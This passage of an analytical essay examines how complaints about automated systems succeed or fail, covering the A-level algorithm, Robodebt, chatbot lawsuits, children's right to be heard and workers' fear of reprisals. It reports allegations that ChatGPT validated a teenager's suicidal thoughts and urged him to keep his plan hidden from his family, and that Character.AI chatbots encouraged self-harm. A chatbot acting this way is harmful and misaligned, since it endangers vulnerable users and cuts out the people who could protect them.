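Four days is very fast, but that counts only from when the pupils found out, and there had been earlier warnings. Halfon (2020), in *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, a letter from the chair of Parliament's Education Committee to the education secretary, lists them. The Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual its help in April, but the two could not agree on confidentiality. In July a former senior education official told ministers that the method might get hundreds of thousands of results wrong. The committee asked Ofqual that month to publish its model, and Ofqual refused. The model's predictions were right only about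 60 per cent of the time.

Ofqual also knew that its method would give the wrong grades to high achievers at weak schools. It expected few such cases and planned to fix those grades on appeal. Appeals would have given those pupils redress without correcting the system, which the reversal did.

The pupils were in an unusually good position to complain about an algorithm. They all got their results on the same day, and their schools knew which grades the teachers had submitted, so a pupil could find out exactly how far the algorithm had lowered her grades. Many had only a few days to save their university places. They also had teachers and parents to object alongside them.

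DeVrio and colleagues credit the student protests with the reversal. Halfon's letter describes confusion inside government and doesn't mention the protests. Ministers wanted to let pupils appeal on the basis of their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on Saturday 15 August, but took them down at about 11pm because they were not what ministers wanted. It met several times that weekend before choosing the teachers' grades. The two accounts are compatible, since the protests could have made the original grades impossible to defend, while the failure of the mock-exam plan left the teachers' grades as the only replacement that was ready.

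The reversal worked less well for pupils taking BTECs, which are vocational qualifications awarded by the company Pearson. Thousands of them had to wait longer for their results, and Halfon found it "mystifying" that officials seemed to have considered BTECs only at the last minute. Tes' *Ofqual chair apologises BTEC results delays* reports that Ofqual said it had the authority to change A-level grades but no power over Pearson's decision. Pearson was due to issue final grades by 28 August, 11 days after the A-level announcement. It isn't clear that BTEC pupils complained any less. They may have waited longer because the protests weren't aimed at Pearson, which had to make the decision.

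Some A-level pupils also lost out when teachers' estimates became the final grades. Their schools had lowered the estimates before submitting them, while other schools had not, and these pupils could blame only their own school.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 to recover benefits the government believed it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took the tax office's figure for the whole year and divided it evenly across the fortnights. If a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, her average was A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count that A$1,000 as income in each fortnight she was on benefits, although she had earned nothing, and bill her for the supposed overpayment.

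Before Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful* in the legal journal LSJ. The scheme was already drawing heavy public criticism, but the government kept relying solely on averaged income until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry by the financial regulator APRA.

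Objecting to a debt was difficult. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain the debt and, for some periods, gave no telephone number. The inquiry also heard that officials refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed six-year-old payslips.

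People who reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, could win. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Terry Carney, a law professor who made some of the rulings, counts 220 first-level decisions that found Robodebt invalid. The government appealed none of them, and Carney accuses it of gaming the tribunal. Hearings at that level were private, and an appeal would have made the rulings public.

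Each of these people got redress, but the department kept using the method on everybody else. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the finding of the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into Robodebt, that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The commission also found that the lack of appeals had shielded the government from bad publicity.

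Part of the explanation is probably just that nobody was looking for a pattern. Ordinary complaints desks have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read an important 2017 ruling. She told the Commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Commission also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

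Complaints from inside the government did not stop the robodebt scheme either. Public servants told the Commission that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The ombudsman and the information commissioner's office also did not stop the scheme.

Going to court finally worked against Robodebt. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and it ended only after that, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That account comes from a government that had campaigned on its opponents' handling of Robodebt, but the dates are consistent with it. The policy change and the ruling came so close together that the prospect of losing may have mattered as much as the judgment.

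In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging. The settlement covered repayments on about 430,000 debts, worth more than A$720 million, according to LSJ. Carney's 220 rulings amount to about one for every 2,000 of those debts. The cancellation applied even to people who had never objected, and in that respect it was the most complete correction of the three.

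It did much less for harm other than the debt itself, including years of fear and hardship. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, or roughly A$250 each for a class that The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* puts at about 450,000 people. A later settlement added A$475 million.

In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing significant first-level rulings and bringing them to the attention of senior officials, so that future objections would reach people who could act on them. It also recommended that the benefits agency record any circumstances that would make it hard for someone to respond to a debt notice.

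### Why were two corrections fast and one slow?

| | GPT-4o's removal | A-level algorithm | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Users who relied on the model, number unknown | Pupils whose grades it lowered | Several hundred thousand current and former benefit recipients |
| Main complainants | Users on X, including subscribers | Pupils, with parents and teachers | Recipients, their advocates and some officials |
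| Their resources | Subscriptions to cancel and a public platform | A teacher's grade for comparison and a shared deadline | Little money and often no records, until lawyers organised a class action |
| Time to correction | Days | Four days after results | About three years after heavy criticism began |
| Left out | Free users and people the model had harmed | BTEC pupils and pupils at strict schools | People with losses beyond the debt itself |

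Robodebt and the A-level algorithm each affected hundreds of thousands of people, but Robodebt took more than 200 times as long to correct, so the number of people harmed doesn't explain the difference in speed. Timing may matter more, because pupils all had the same grievance on the same morning, whereas Robodebt notices arrived week by week in separate households.

Publicity was not enough either. Robodebt was widely publicized by the end of 2016, but people knew about the suffering long before they knew how often the tribunal had ruled against the scheme. If those rulings had been public from 2017, ministers would have found it harder to dismiss the complaints. The GPT-4o campaign is another reason to doubt that publicity alone brings results, because campaigners posted most in February 2026, when they lost.

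Revenue fits two of the cases well as an explanation. OpenAI's account of the restoration mentions paying users, who could cancel. By the time of the retirement, its figures suggested that few people used the model, so OpenAI had less to lose. Robodebt existed to save money, and every objection the government accepted reduced the savings. But pupils were not Ofqual's customers, and any comparable power they had over ministers came from public opinion and their parents' votes.

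Legal risk best explains why Robodebt ended and why the rulings before 2019 achieved so little. The government could absorb losing 220 individual cases, but not a court judgment against the whole method or a claim on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people. ChatGPT users had no obvious legal right to GPT-4o, so legal risk does not explain why OpenAI restored it. Legal risk may have contributed to the model's later retirement, because chatbot companies were by then facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, but OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

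I find the difficulty of backing down at least as convincing an explanation as any of these. OpenAI still had GPT-4o and only had to make it available. Ofqual already held a complete set of teachers' grades. The Australian government, by contrast, had to repay hundreds of millions of dollars and admit that it had acted unlawfully. This would also explain why BTEC pupils waited, since nobody had replacement grades ready to issue to them on 17 August. But it is easy to find an explanation that fits three cases after looking at them, so this one needs testing on others.

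### What three cases cannot prove

All three cases are famous partly because the complaints eventually succeeded. A system that harmed people who never attracted attention would not be on anyone's list of examples. The cases therefore can't show how often complaints work, or how much a subscription or a good lawyer improves the chances. People who can cancel a subscription may also be more confident writers with more free time, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages.

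These cases can rule out some simple claims. Robodebt, for example, refutes the idea that a developer or government will quickly correct any harm that is large and well publicised. To go further, a researcher would have to start from a list of decisions compiled without regard to whether anyone had protested. Retired chatbots would be a reasonable place to begin. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and said in its announcement that only GPT-4o "deserves special context".

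## How can children and people who fear reprisals be heard?

Some people harmed by an AI system cannot complain effectively, some are afraid to, and some have stopped expecting better treatment. A seven-year-old needs someone to help her complain or to complain for her, while a courier who could lose his job needs protection from his employer. Neither remedy would do much for a benefit claimant who believes that unfair refusals are normal for someone like her.

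### A child's right to a say

International law already gives children a right to be heard. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General Comment No. 12, The right of the child to be heard* (2009) interprets Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The article requires governments to let any child who can form her own views express them freely "in all matters affecting the child", and to give those views due weight according to her age and maturity. In court cases and other official proceedings, she can speak directly or through a representative.

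The committee reads the article broadly. It says governments should presume that a child can form views instead of making her prove it, and it discourages minimum ages for being heard. A child does not need to understand every aspect of a question. She can also convey a view through play, drawing or facial expressions. A four-year-old who keeps shutting a talking toy in a cupboard may be giving her opinion of it, but the manufacturer is unlikely to find out.

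Article 12 binds governments, not companies, and the United States has never ratified the Convention. *Committee on the Rights of the Child and Article 12* reports that governments that did ratify it often fall short, and recommends that the committee organise its advice around a model by the legal scholar Laura Lundy. In Lundy's model, a child needs a safe space to form a view, help expressing it, an audience with a duty to listen, and some influence on the outcome. A thumbs-down button lets a teenager express a view but doesn't guarantee an audience or any influence.

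The third version of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* uses the Convention on the Rights of the Child to set 10 requirements for governments and companies, including regulatory oversight, safety, privacy and transparency. UNICEF also wants developers to do more than keep children away from harm. Its *Child Centric AI* says that content filters, age checks and parental controls are necessary, but that on their own they treat children "as an afterthought".

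Consulting children carries risks too. Participants quoted in UNICEF's *From principles to practice* were unsure whether children should help test AI systems, and wondered whether developers could ask caregivers or use synthetic data instead. A 10-year-old should not have to search for a chatbot's most disturbing answers. She could still help decide what the chatbot should do when a child is upset, since a caregiver may not know what she would say.

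### What did the parents' lawsuits change?

Parents have been the most prominent people speaking for children harmed by chatbots, but the best-known cases began only after a child had died. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, in October 2024, seven months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia alleged that the company had failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship that drew Sewell away from his family. She also alleged that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

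A year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025 and introduce a new age-checking system (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to this decision. The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators but did not mention the lawsuits, according to Futurism's *Scratch That*. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* adds that the changes followed feedback from regulators, parents and safety experts. The lawsuits probably prompted some of the news reports, so they may have influenced the decision indirectly.

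In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, but the terms were not immediately available. A settlement can compensate a family, but if its terms stay private, other parents and developers learn little from it.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts, and that ChatGPT validated those thoughts and helped him plan his death. When Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find signs of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep them hidden. If so, it discouraged him from alerting the people best placed to object on his behalf.

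OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blames misuse and says Adam broke its terms of service. OpenAI also says that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, and that he told ChatGPT people around him had ignored his requests for help.

OpenAI may have had evidence that Adam Raine was at risk long before his parents complained. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports the family's allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. On these figures, the warnings began about four months before he died and eight months before his parents sued. The family learned of ChatGPT's role "only by chance", their lawyer told People magazine,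 as quoted in CafeMom's *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide* (2025). Parents who never saw their child's chats would have had no reason to blame a chatbot.

Within five weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI launched parental controls, described in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent and a teenager can link their accounts, which puts stricter content limits on the teenager's account. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parents if they see signs of acute distress.

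This protection works only if the child's account is linked to a parent's. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, almost seven months after the launch. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that nobody warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If his account was not linked to a parent's, the system could not have alerted them.

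In August 2026 OpenAI made its protections less dependent on parents. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that applies automatically to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI has also started to publish tests of how its models handle conversations with under-18s about self-harm and eating disorders. Such tests can reveal a fault before any child or parent complains.

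State governments have since become proxies too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that Florida sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, including to parents. An attorney general does not need to have lost a child to sue, and can act for children whose families do not know what happened, but the office still has to learn about the harm somehow.

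It is hard to tell whether the companies' changes have worked. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, much of which became public only in October 2026, alleges that chatbots encouraged self-harm and starvation in 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour. That is mildly encouraging, but a journalist can try only a few of the conversations a distressed teenager might have.

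Late complaints can also reach a company that no longer has the money to respond. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. In the United States, bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company.

### When parents and children want different things

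The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warns that a child's interests may conflict with those of her parents, who are the obvious people to speak for her. It says a representative must convey the child's views correctly, even if the representative disagrees with them.

Under OpenAI's parental controls, parents cannot read their teenager's conversations but may receive an alert about acute distress, according to Thurrott. That is probably a sensible compromise for most families. However, if a girl is distressed because her father hits her, alerting him could put her in danger. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety "ahead of privacy and freedom", but here the girl's safety depends on her privacy. A developer could reduce the risk by letting teenagers name another adult to contact, such as an aunt or a teacher.

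Parents can also stop OpenAI from using their teenager's conversations to train its models. They may have good reasons, but the models then learn nothing from the teenager's reactions. The decision is the parent's, even if the teenager wants her conversations to be used.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats also took away something some young people valued. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes them using its characters for emotional relief, for fun and to explore who they are. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a bioethics professor's warning that abruptly losing the chatbots might itself put some of them at risk. The ban may still have been right. Article 12 gives a child's views due weight but does not make them decisive, and a teenager who depends on a chatbot may want to keep it even though it is hurting him.

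But bans also make some children harder to hear. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that it was easy to sign up to Character.AI with a false age. A 15-year-old who gives a false age appears as an adult in the company's records. If a chatbot then harms her, she cannot report it as a child without admitting that she broke the rules. OpenAI's response to the Raines shows that a company may use a breach of its terms against the user.

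Developers also choose which proxies to consult. OpenAI says experts, advocacy groups and two attorneys general informed its parental controls, but does not mention teenagers. One of those groups, Common Sense Media, called the controls "a good starting point". Its research institute later rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The group was evidently still willing to criticise a company that had consulted it, which is important in a proxy.

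### What teenagers raised that parents did not

Teenagers have named risks that their parents overlooked. For *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI*, Yu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven teenagers and 13 parents and analysed discussions on Reddit. Parents worried mainly about data collection, misinformation and inappropriate content. Teenagers were more worried about becoming addicted to relationships with chatbots, and about people using AI to spread harmful material within their social groups. They also objected to AI applications using their personal data without permission. Many parents did not know that teenagers turned to chatbots for emotional support.

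Seven teenagers are too few to show how common these worries are. But they described the danger of attachment in the same year that Garcia sued, and it did not take a death for them to raise it. A developer that consulted only parents might have concentrated on filtering content, which would do little about a chatbot that is polite and accurate but hard to stop using.

Larger studies have looked for the same difference in public posts. *What Parents Can See* (2026) searched for mentions of AI in about 1.16 million posts from two forums for teenagers and 369,000 from three parenting forums, and describes the two groups' accounts as divergent. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studies teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, using 9,172 quotations from 2,254 posts in one Reddit forum about Character.AI. The company could have looked there for signs of trouble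 without waiting for parents to sue, although Reddit posts have their own selection bias.

Younger children can also contribute, sometimes by refusing to use AI. For *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025), researchers at the Alan Turing Institute ran workshops with children aged 9 to 11 in Scottish schools. Some children decided not to use AI after learning about its environmental costs. In a developer's usage data, these children would simply have looked uninterested.

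### Adults who need help to communicate

Some adults also rely on others to pass on their objections, for example after a severe stroke or in advanced dementia. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to help them make their own decisions. When nobody can establish what a person wants, the convention's oversight committee asks for the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than a judgement about her best interests.

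This changes what a proxy should say. Suppose a woman with dementia keeps pulling off a wristband that lets an AI system monitor her at night. A nurse may say that the wristband is good for her. The woman's sister may know that she has always hated anything tight on her wrists, and suggest a sensor under the mattress. The sister's account is closer to what the committee asks for. The nurse also has a conflict of interest if the wristband saves him from checking on residents every hour.

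A proxy can unknowingly substitute their own words for those of the person they speak for. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while they type. *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (Wheeler and colleagues, 1993) describes a test in which the helper and the disabled person saw different pictures. The typed words described what the helper had seen. The helpers sincerely believed the words were the disabled person's, so asking them would not have exposed the problem. Anyone who relies on a proxy needs an independent check, such as watching whether the woman with dementia leaves the new sensor alone.

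### Why obedience can hide resistance

People who fear reprisals often know exactly what is wrong and could explain it well. The political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s, when combine harvesters were taking away poor villagers' work. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he describes how the poor villagers stayed polite to richer farmers while they worked slowly, feigned ignorance, pilfered grain and gossiped. If they had protested openly, they could have lost the work they still had.

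In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott calls what subordinates say in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say among themselves the hidden transcript. Neither side's public behaviour reliably shows what they think. A landlord who hears only deference may believe his tenants are content, and they have good reason not to correct him.

AI systems that learn from behaviour mostly have access to what people say and do in front of those with power over them. A warehouse worker who accepts every shift from a scheduling system would have the same record whether she likes the schedule or has seen a colleague punished for refusing a shift.

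A weakness of Scott's account is that almost any behaviour can fit it. If open protest shows discontent and obedience shows hidden discontent, no evidence could show that people are satisfied. Someone who steals from a warehouse, for example, may just want the goods. It is therefore safer to treat theft and other workarounds as a reason to investigate than as proof of a grievance.

### Workarounds that look like noise or fraud

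*The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (Cameron, 2024) reports a seven-year study of ride-hailing drivers in the United States who are managed by algorithms. Some drivers generally followed the app's prompts, while others manipulated the information they gave it to get better results. When many drivers use similar workarounds, the pattern can show engineers where the system's rules conflict with the job. For example, if many drivers cancel trips from one airport, the fare may not cover the wait. But software that assesses each driver separately may treat a few cancellations as noise and frequent ones as misconduct.

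More surprisingly, Cameron found that both kinds of driver came to see themselves as skilful and put effort into the work. Workarounds may therefore make an unfair system more bearable and reduce the pressure to change it. Drivers who have learned to beat the app might even oppose a repair that made their skill worthless.

Obeying a bad rule can also make the rule harsher. *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, a 2020 article in the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre meal delivery had fallen from 60 minutes in 2016 to 38 in 2018. Riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic to avoid penalties for lateness. Their fast times then became data suggesting that riders could meet short deadlines. If a system recorded only arrival times, those data would support even tighter deadlines, because they would not show that riders had broken the law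 to arrive on time.

A worker can lose her income if a company mistakes her workaround for fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud. The court found that Uber's human reviewers had done little more than a symbolic check. A better process would ask the driver for an explanation before closing the account, and record the answer as possible evidence about the system. If 50 drivers give the same reason for the same workaround, an engineer should review the rule they are working around.

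Asking drivers for explanations has its own risk, because a platform that learns about a workaround may block it without fixing its cause. Drivers will explain themselves honestly only if they trust the platform not to do this.

### Who can complain without losing a job?

When people suffer the same harm, those with more to fear from reprisals are less likely to complain. Suppose an algorithm underpays two couriers by £400 a year, and each has a 50 per cent chance of recovering a year's underpayment by complaining. A complaint is then worth £200 on average. Both think there is a 3 per cent chance that they will lose the job for complaining. One has savings and would lose £3,000 if he lost the job, so his expected loss is £90 (0.03 × £3,000). The other has rent due and would lose £10,000, so his expected loss is £300. That is more than a complaint is worth, so only the courier with savings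 complains.

An anonymous channel that cut the risk to 1 per cent would lower the second courier's expected cost to £100, and she would complain too. But anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small workplace. If only one courier at a depot uses a wheelchair-accessible van, a complaint about routes for that van identifies her. Investigators may also need to ask an anonymous complainant for details, which they can do through a secure mailbox that lets both sides exchange messages. But a company still cannot correct her pay without knowing who she is.

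Some schemes protect the first person to complain by making sure she is not the only one. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ayres and Unkovic propose that a neutral body should hold each complaint until others have filed similar ones. If the threshold is three, a courier's report stays sealed until two colleagues report the same fault. This works well for faults that affect many people, but a person with a rare problem would wait indefinitely unless the operator let her release the complaint herself.

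Unions also reduce fear, because a union official whom the employer does not pay can present a complaint from 200 couriers without naming any of them. The cost of a lawyer or a data expert is small when 200 people share it. In the Amsterdam case, a British union for app workers supported the drivers. Freeman and Medoff (1984), in *What Do Unions Do?*, developed Hirschman's idea of voice to explain why workers in unions are less likely to quit. But many platform workers are legally self-employed, have no union and may never meet each other. A European Union directive on platform work, which member states must implement by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to provide a private way for workers to contact each other and their representatives.

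A union can also fail to represent some of its members. If 150 couriers want more evening shifts and 50 with young children want fewer, a union official has reason to side with the 150, and the other 50 would need another way to be heard.

An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints, can help people who belong to no group. Many ombudsmen can start an inquiry on their own, so nobody has to come forward first. But they can usually only recommend changes, and Robodebt continued despite Australia's ombudsman. To investigate an AI system, an ombudsman would also need access to its records. Without them, she could hear a courier's story but not find out how many others the same rule had affected.

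None of these protections makes the hidden transcript fully public. They work best when the worker already believes that she deserves better treatment.

### People who have stopped expecting better

*Sour Grapes* (Jon Elster, 1983) explains adaptive preferences using the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, a person adapts by lowering what she wants without noticing, which is different from deliberately learning to want less. A runner who takes up swimming after an injury, for example, may have made a sensible choice.

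The economist Amartya Sen showed how badly such adaptation can distort what people report. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. About 48.5 per cent of widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in Indian society, so Sen found it implausible that they were so much healthier. He concluded that public policy should not rely on people's own sense of how well they are doing.

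Martha Nussbaum reports a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women in a dry region of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this, since they knew no other way of living. After it did, they began asking the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

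Their complaints increased when their prospects improved. A developer that judged its system by the number of complaints might therefore mistake progress for failure. If a benefits agency explained its algorithm clearly for the first time, appeals might double because claimants had learned they could expect an accurate decision.

Nussbaum's remedy is to judge people's situations against a list of things everyone should be able to have, such as bodily health and some control over their environment. An auditor of an AI system could similarly check whether claimants get the money the law entitles them to, whatever they say about the service. User satisfaction would then no longer count as proof that the system works. Thumbs-up ratings call for the same caution, because some users gave them to conversations that may have disempowered them.

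### Who decides that someone wants too little?

Critics could call this remedy paternalistic, because a developer that can dismiss a person's stated preference as adapted can dismiss any preference it finds inconvenient. Uma Narayan makes a related objection in *Minds of Their Own* (2002). She argues that outsiders tend to see women who veil as dupes of their culture, when many are bargaining within limits they understand. A woman may dislike the veil but keep wearing it because she values the respect it brings her.

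Serene Khader replies in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that we can question a preference without calling the person holding it irrational or incapable of choosing. She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would be likely to change in better ones. A woman's preference for eating last and least in her family because she believes women need less food probably meets these criteria.

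Even then, Khader does not let outsiders overrule the person. Their suspicion is a reason to start a conversation in which the person helps decide what flourishing means in her life and what, if anything, should change. They may discover that she had sensible reasons. Khader also prefers improving people's options to forcing them to choose differently.

Her approach suggests a practical test. Suppose an algorithm schedules 15-minute visits for elderly people who need care at home, and most of them say this is fine. The care company could offer a random sample of them 30-minute visits for two months and then let them choose which length to keep. If most keep the longer visits, their earlier satisfaction was poor evidence that 15 minutes was enough. If many go back, perhaps because they dislike having a stranger in the house, the company was wrong to feel sorry for them.

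The test is expensive, and people may adapt to the new arrangement just as they did to the old one. It also can't settle cases where the better option does not exist yet. But it considerably weakens the charge of paternalism, because the people receiving care make the final choice after trying the alternative.

### Will objections still matter if nobody needs our work?

All these remedies depend on someone with power having a reason to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this reason could disappear. Companies treat people tolerably well partly because they need workers and customers. Governments similarly need taxpayers and soldiers, and find it easier to rule people who broadly consent. If AI systems replaced most of what people contribute, institutions could neglect people's interests with much less harm to themselves.

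A company that kept expensive human staff would lose to competitors that didn't, and a government that taxed AI companies would come to depend on their profits. Those companies could then use their wealth to influence the laws that protect everyone else. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling, and each change might look reasonable on its own.

The Uber and Lyft drivers who switched off their apps together raised their fares because the companies could not carry passengers without them. People could lose this kind of leverage. The same protest would achieve nothing against a fleet of self-driving cars. The drivers could still send complaints, perhaps thousands of them, but the company would have less reason to read them.

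One reply is that people can have power without being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians seek their support because they vote. The victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme could not pressure the government by withholding labour, but they won in court and the government cancelled their debts. If people keep their votes, property and legal rights, they may be able to make institutions serve them even if AI runs the economy.

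Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such rights survive only while powerful institutions have reasons to respect them. Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that resource wealth had no general tendency to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

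This evidence somewhat supports the reply, particularly where strong rights came first. But it doesn't refute the argument, because no country has yet had to keep its promises to people whose cooperation it didn't need at all. Even the richest oil state needs soldiers, officials and engineers who could refuse to cooperate.

Children have always had little bargaining power of their own. They have no vote and usually no wages to withhold, so they depend on adults who have both. If those adults lost their bargaining power, the children would lose much of theirs too, even if they had a perfect right to be heard.

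## Can people who are not yet born have a complaint?

A harmed child may be able to object as an adult, but somebody born in 2250 can't object in time to a decision made today, because everyone who made it will be dead. And if the decision helped bring about that person's birth, it isn't obvious that they have anything to complain about.

### Wrongs as complaints

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. To test a principle under this view, called contractualism, we compare the complaints individuals would have against it with those they would have against the alternatives.

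Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him, even if millions of people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his and the viewers' smaller complaints can't be added together to outweigh it.

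A complaint in this sense is a reason that a person has, whether or not she voices it, so it is very different from an entry in a complaints database. A courier who is too frightened to speak can have a complaint, and perhaps someone not yet born can too.

### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why this question is harder than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one of his cases, in which a community can either conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that.

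Suppose Anna is born in 2250, after the community has chosen depletion. On an invented scale where anything above 0 is a life worth living, her life scores 50. People born in 2250 under conservation would have scored 80, so she seems to have an obvious complaint.

But the policy also affected who was born. It changed which jobs people took, where they lived and whom they met. Even couples who would have met anyway conceived at different moments, from a different egg or sperm, and so had different children. After two centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Under conservation, somebody else would have had a life at 80, and Anna would never have existed. Since her life is worth living, she cannot say that depletion made her worse off, and neither can anyone else born that year.

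This leaves three claims that cannot all be true:

- A choice is wrong only if it is bad for somebody.
- Depletion is bad for nobody.
- Depletion is wrong.

A few philosophers give up the last claim. Giving it up is easier to accept for private choices, since two parents do not obviously do wrong by having a child together when each could have had a healthier child with someone else. It is much harder to accept when a whole society leaves its successors poor for a small gain.

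Others question the second claim. Before the community chose, Anna's chance of existing was tiny under either policy. If it was one in a trillion under both, depletion did not improve her chance of being born, and it lowered the quality of life she could expect if she was. The argument doesn't work for some cases, such as an embryo that a clinic selects for implantation, which does owe its existence to that choice. Some will also feel that odds calculated before Anna existed are irrelevant once she is alive and glad of it.

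The problem also doesn't apply to children who are already alive when the community chooses. They will exist whatever it decides, so a bad policy can make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### Three replies and what they cost

The simplest reply is that a choice can be wrong without being bad for anyone in particular. A world where everyone has a wellbeing of 80 is better than one where the same number of people have a wellbeing of 50, whoever they are. On the best-known version of this impersonal view, we should aim for the greatest total wellbeing. Ten billion people at 80 have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion. On this view, the second world is therefore better, even if it includes the original ten billion people, now reduced to 1. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some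 philosophers reply that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it. The impersonal view also creates a problem for a complaint system, because the wrong no longer has a victim and a representative would be speaking for a total amount of wellbeing rather than for people.

Rahul Kumar tries to show that a future person can still be the victim of a wrong. When we test a principle in Scanlon's way, we consider positions that somebody might occupy, such as living after earlier generations have used up resources, rather than named individuals. According to *Navigating Nonidentity*, which examines the approach critically, Kumar holds that a future person is wronged when others treat her under a principle that someone in her type of position could reject. On this view, Anna has a complaint because she occupies such a position, and she does not have to show that she would otherwise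 have been better off.

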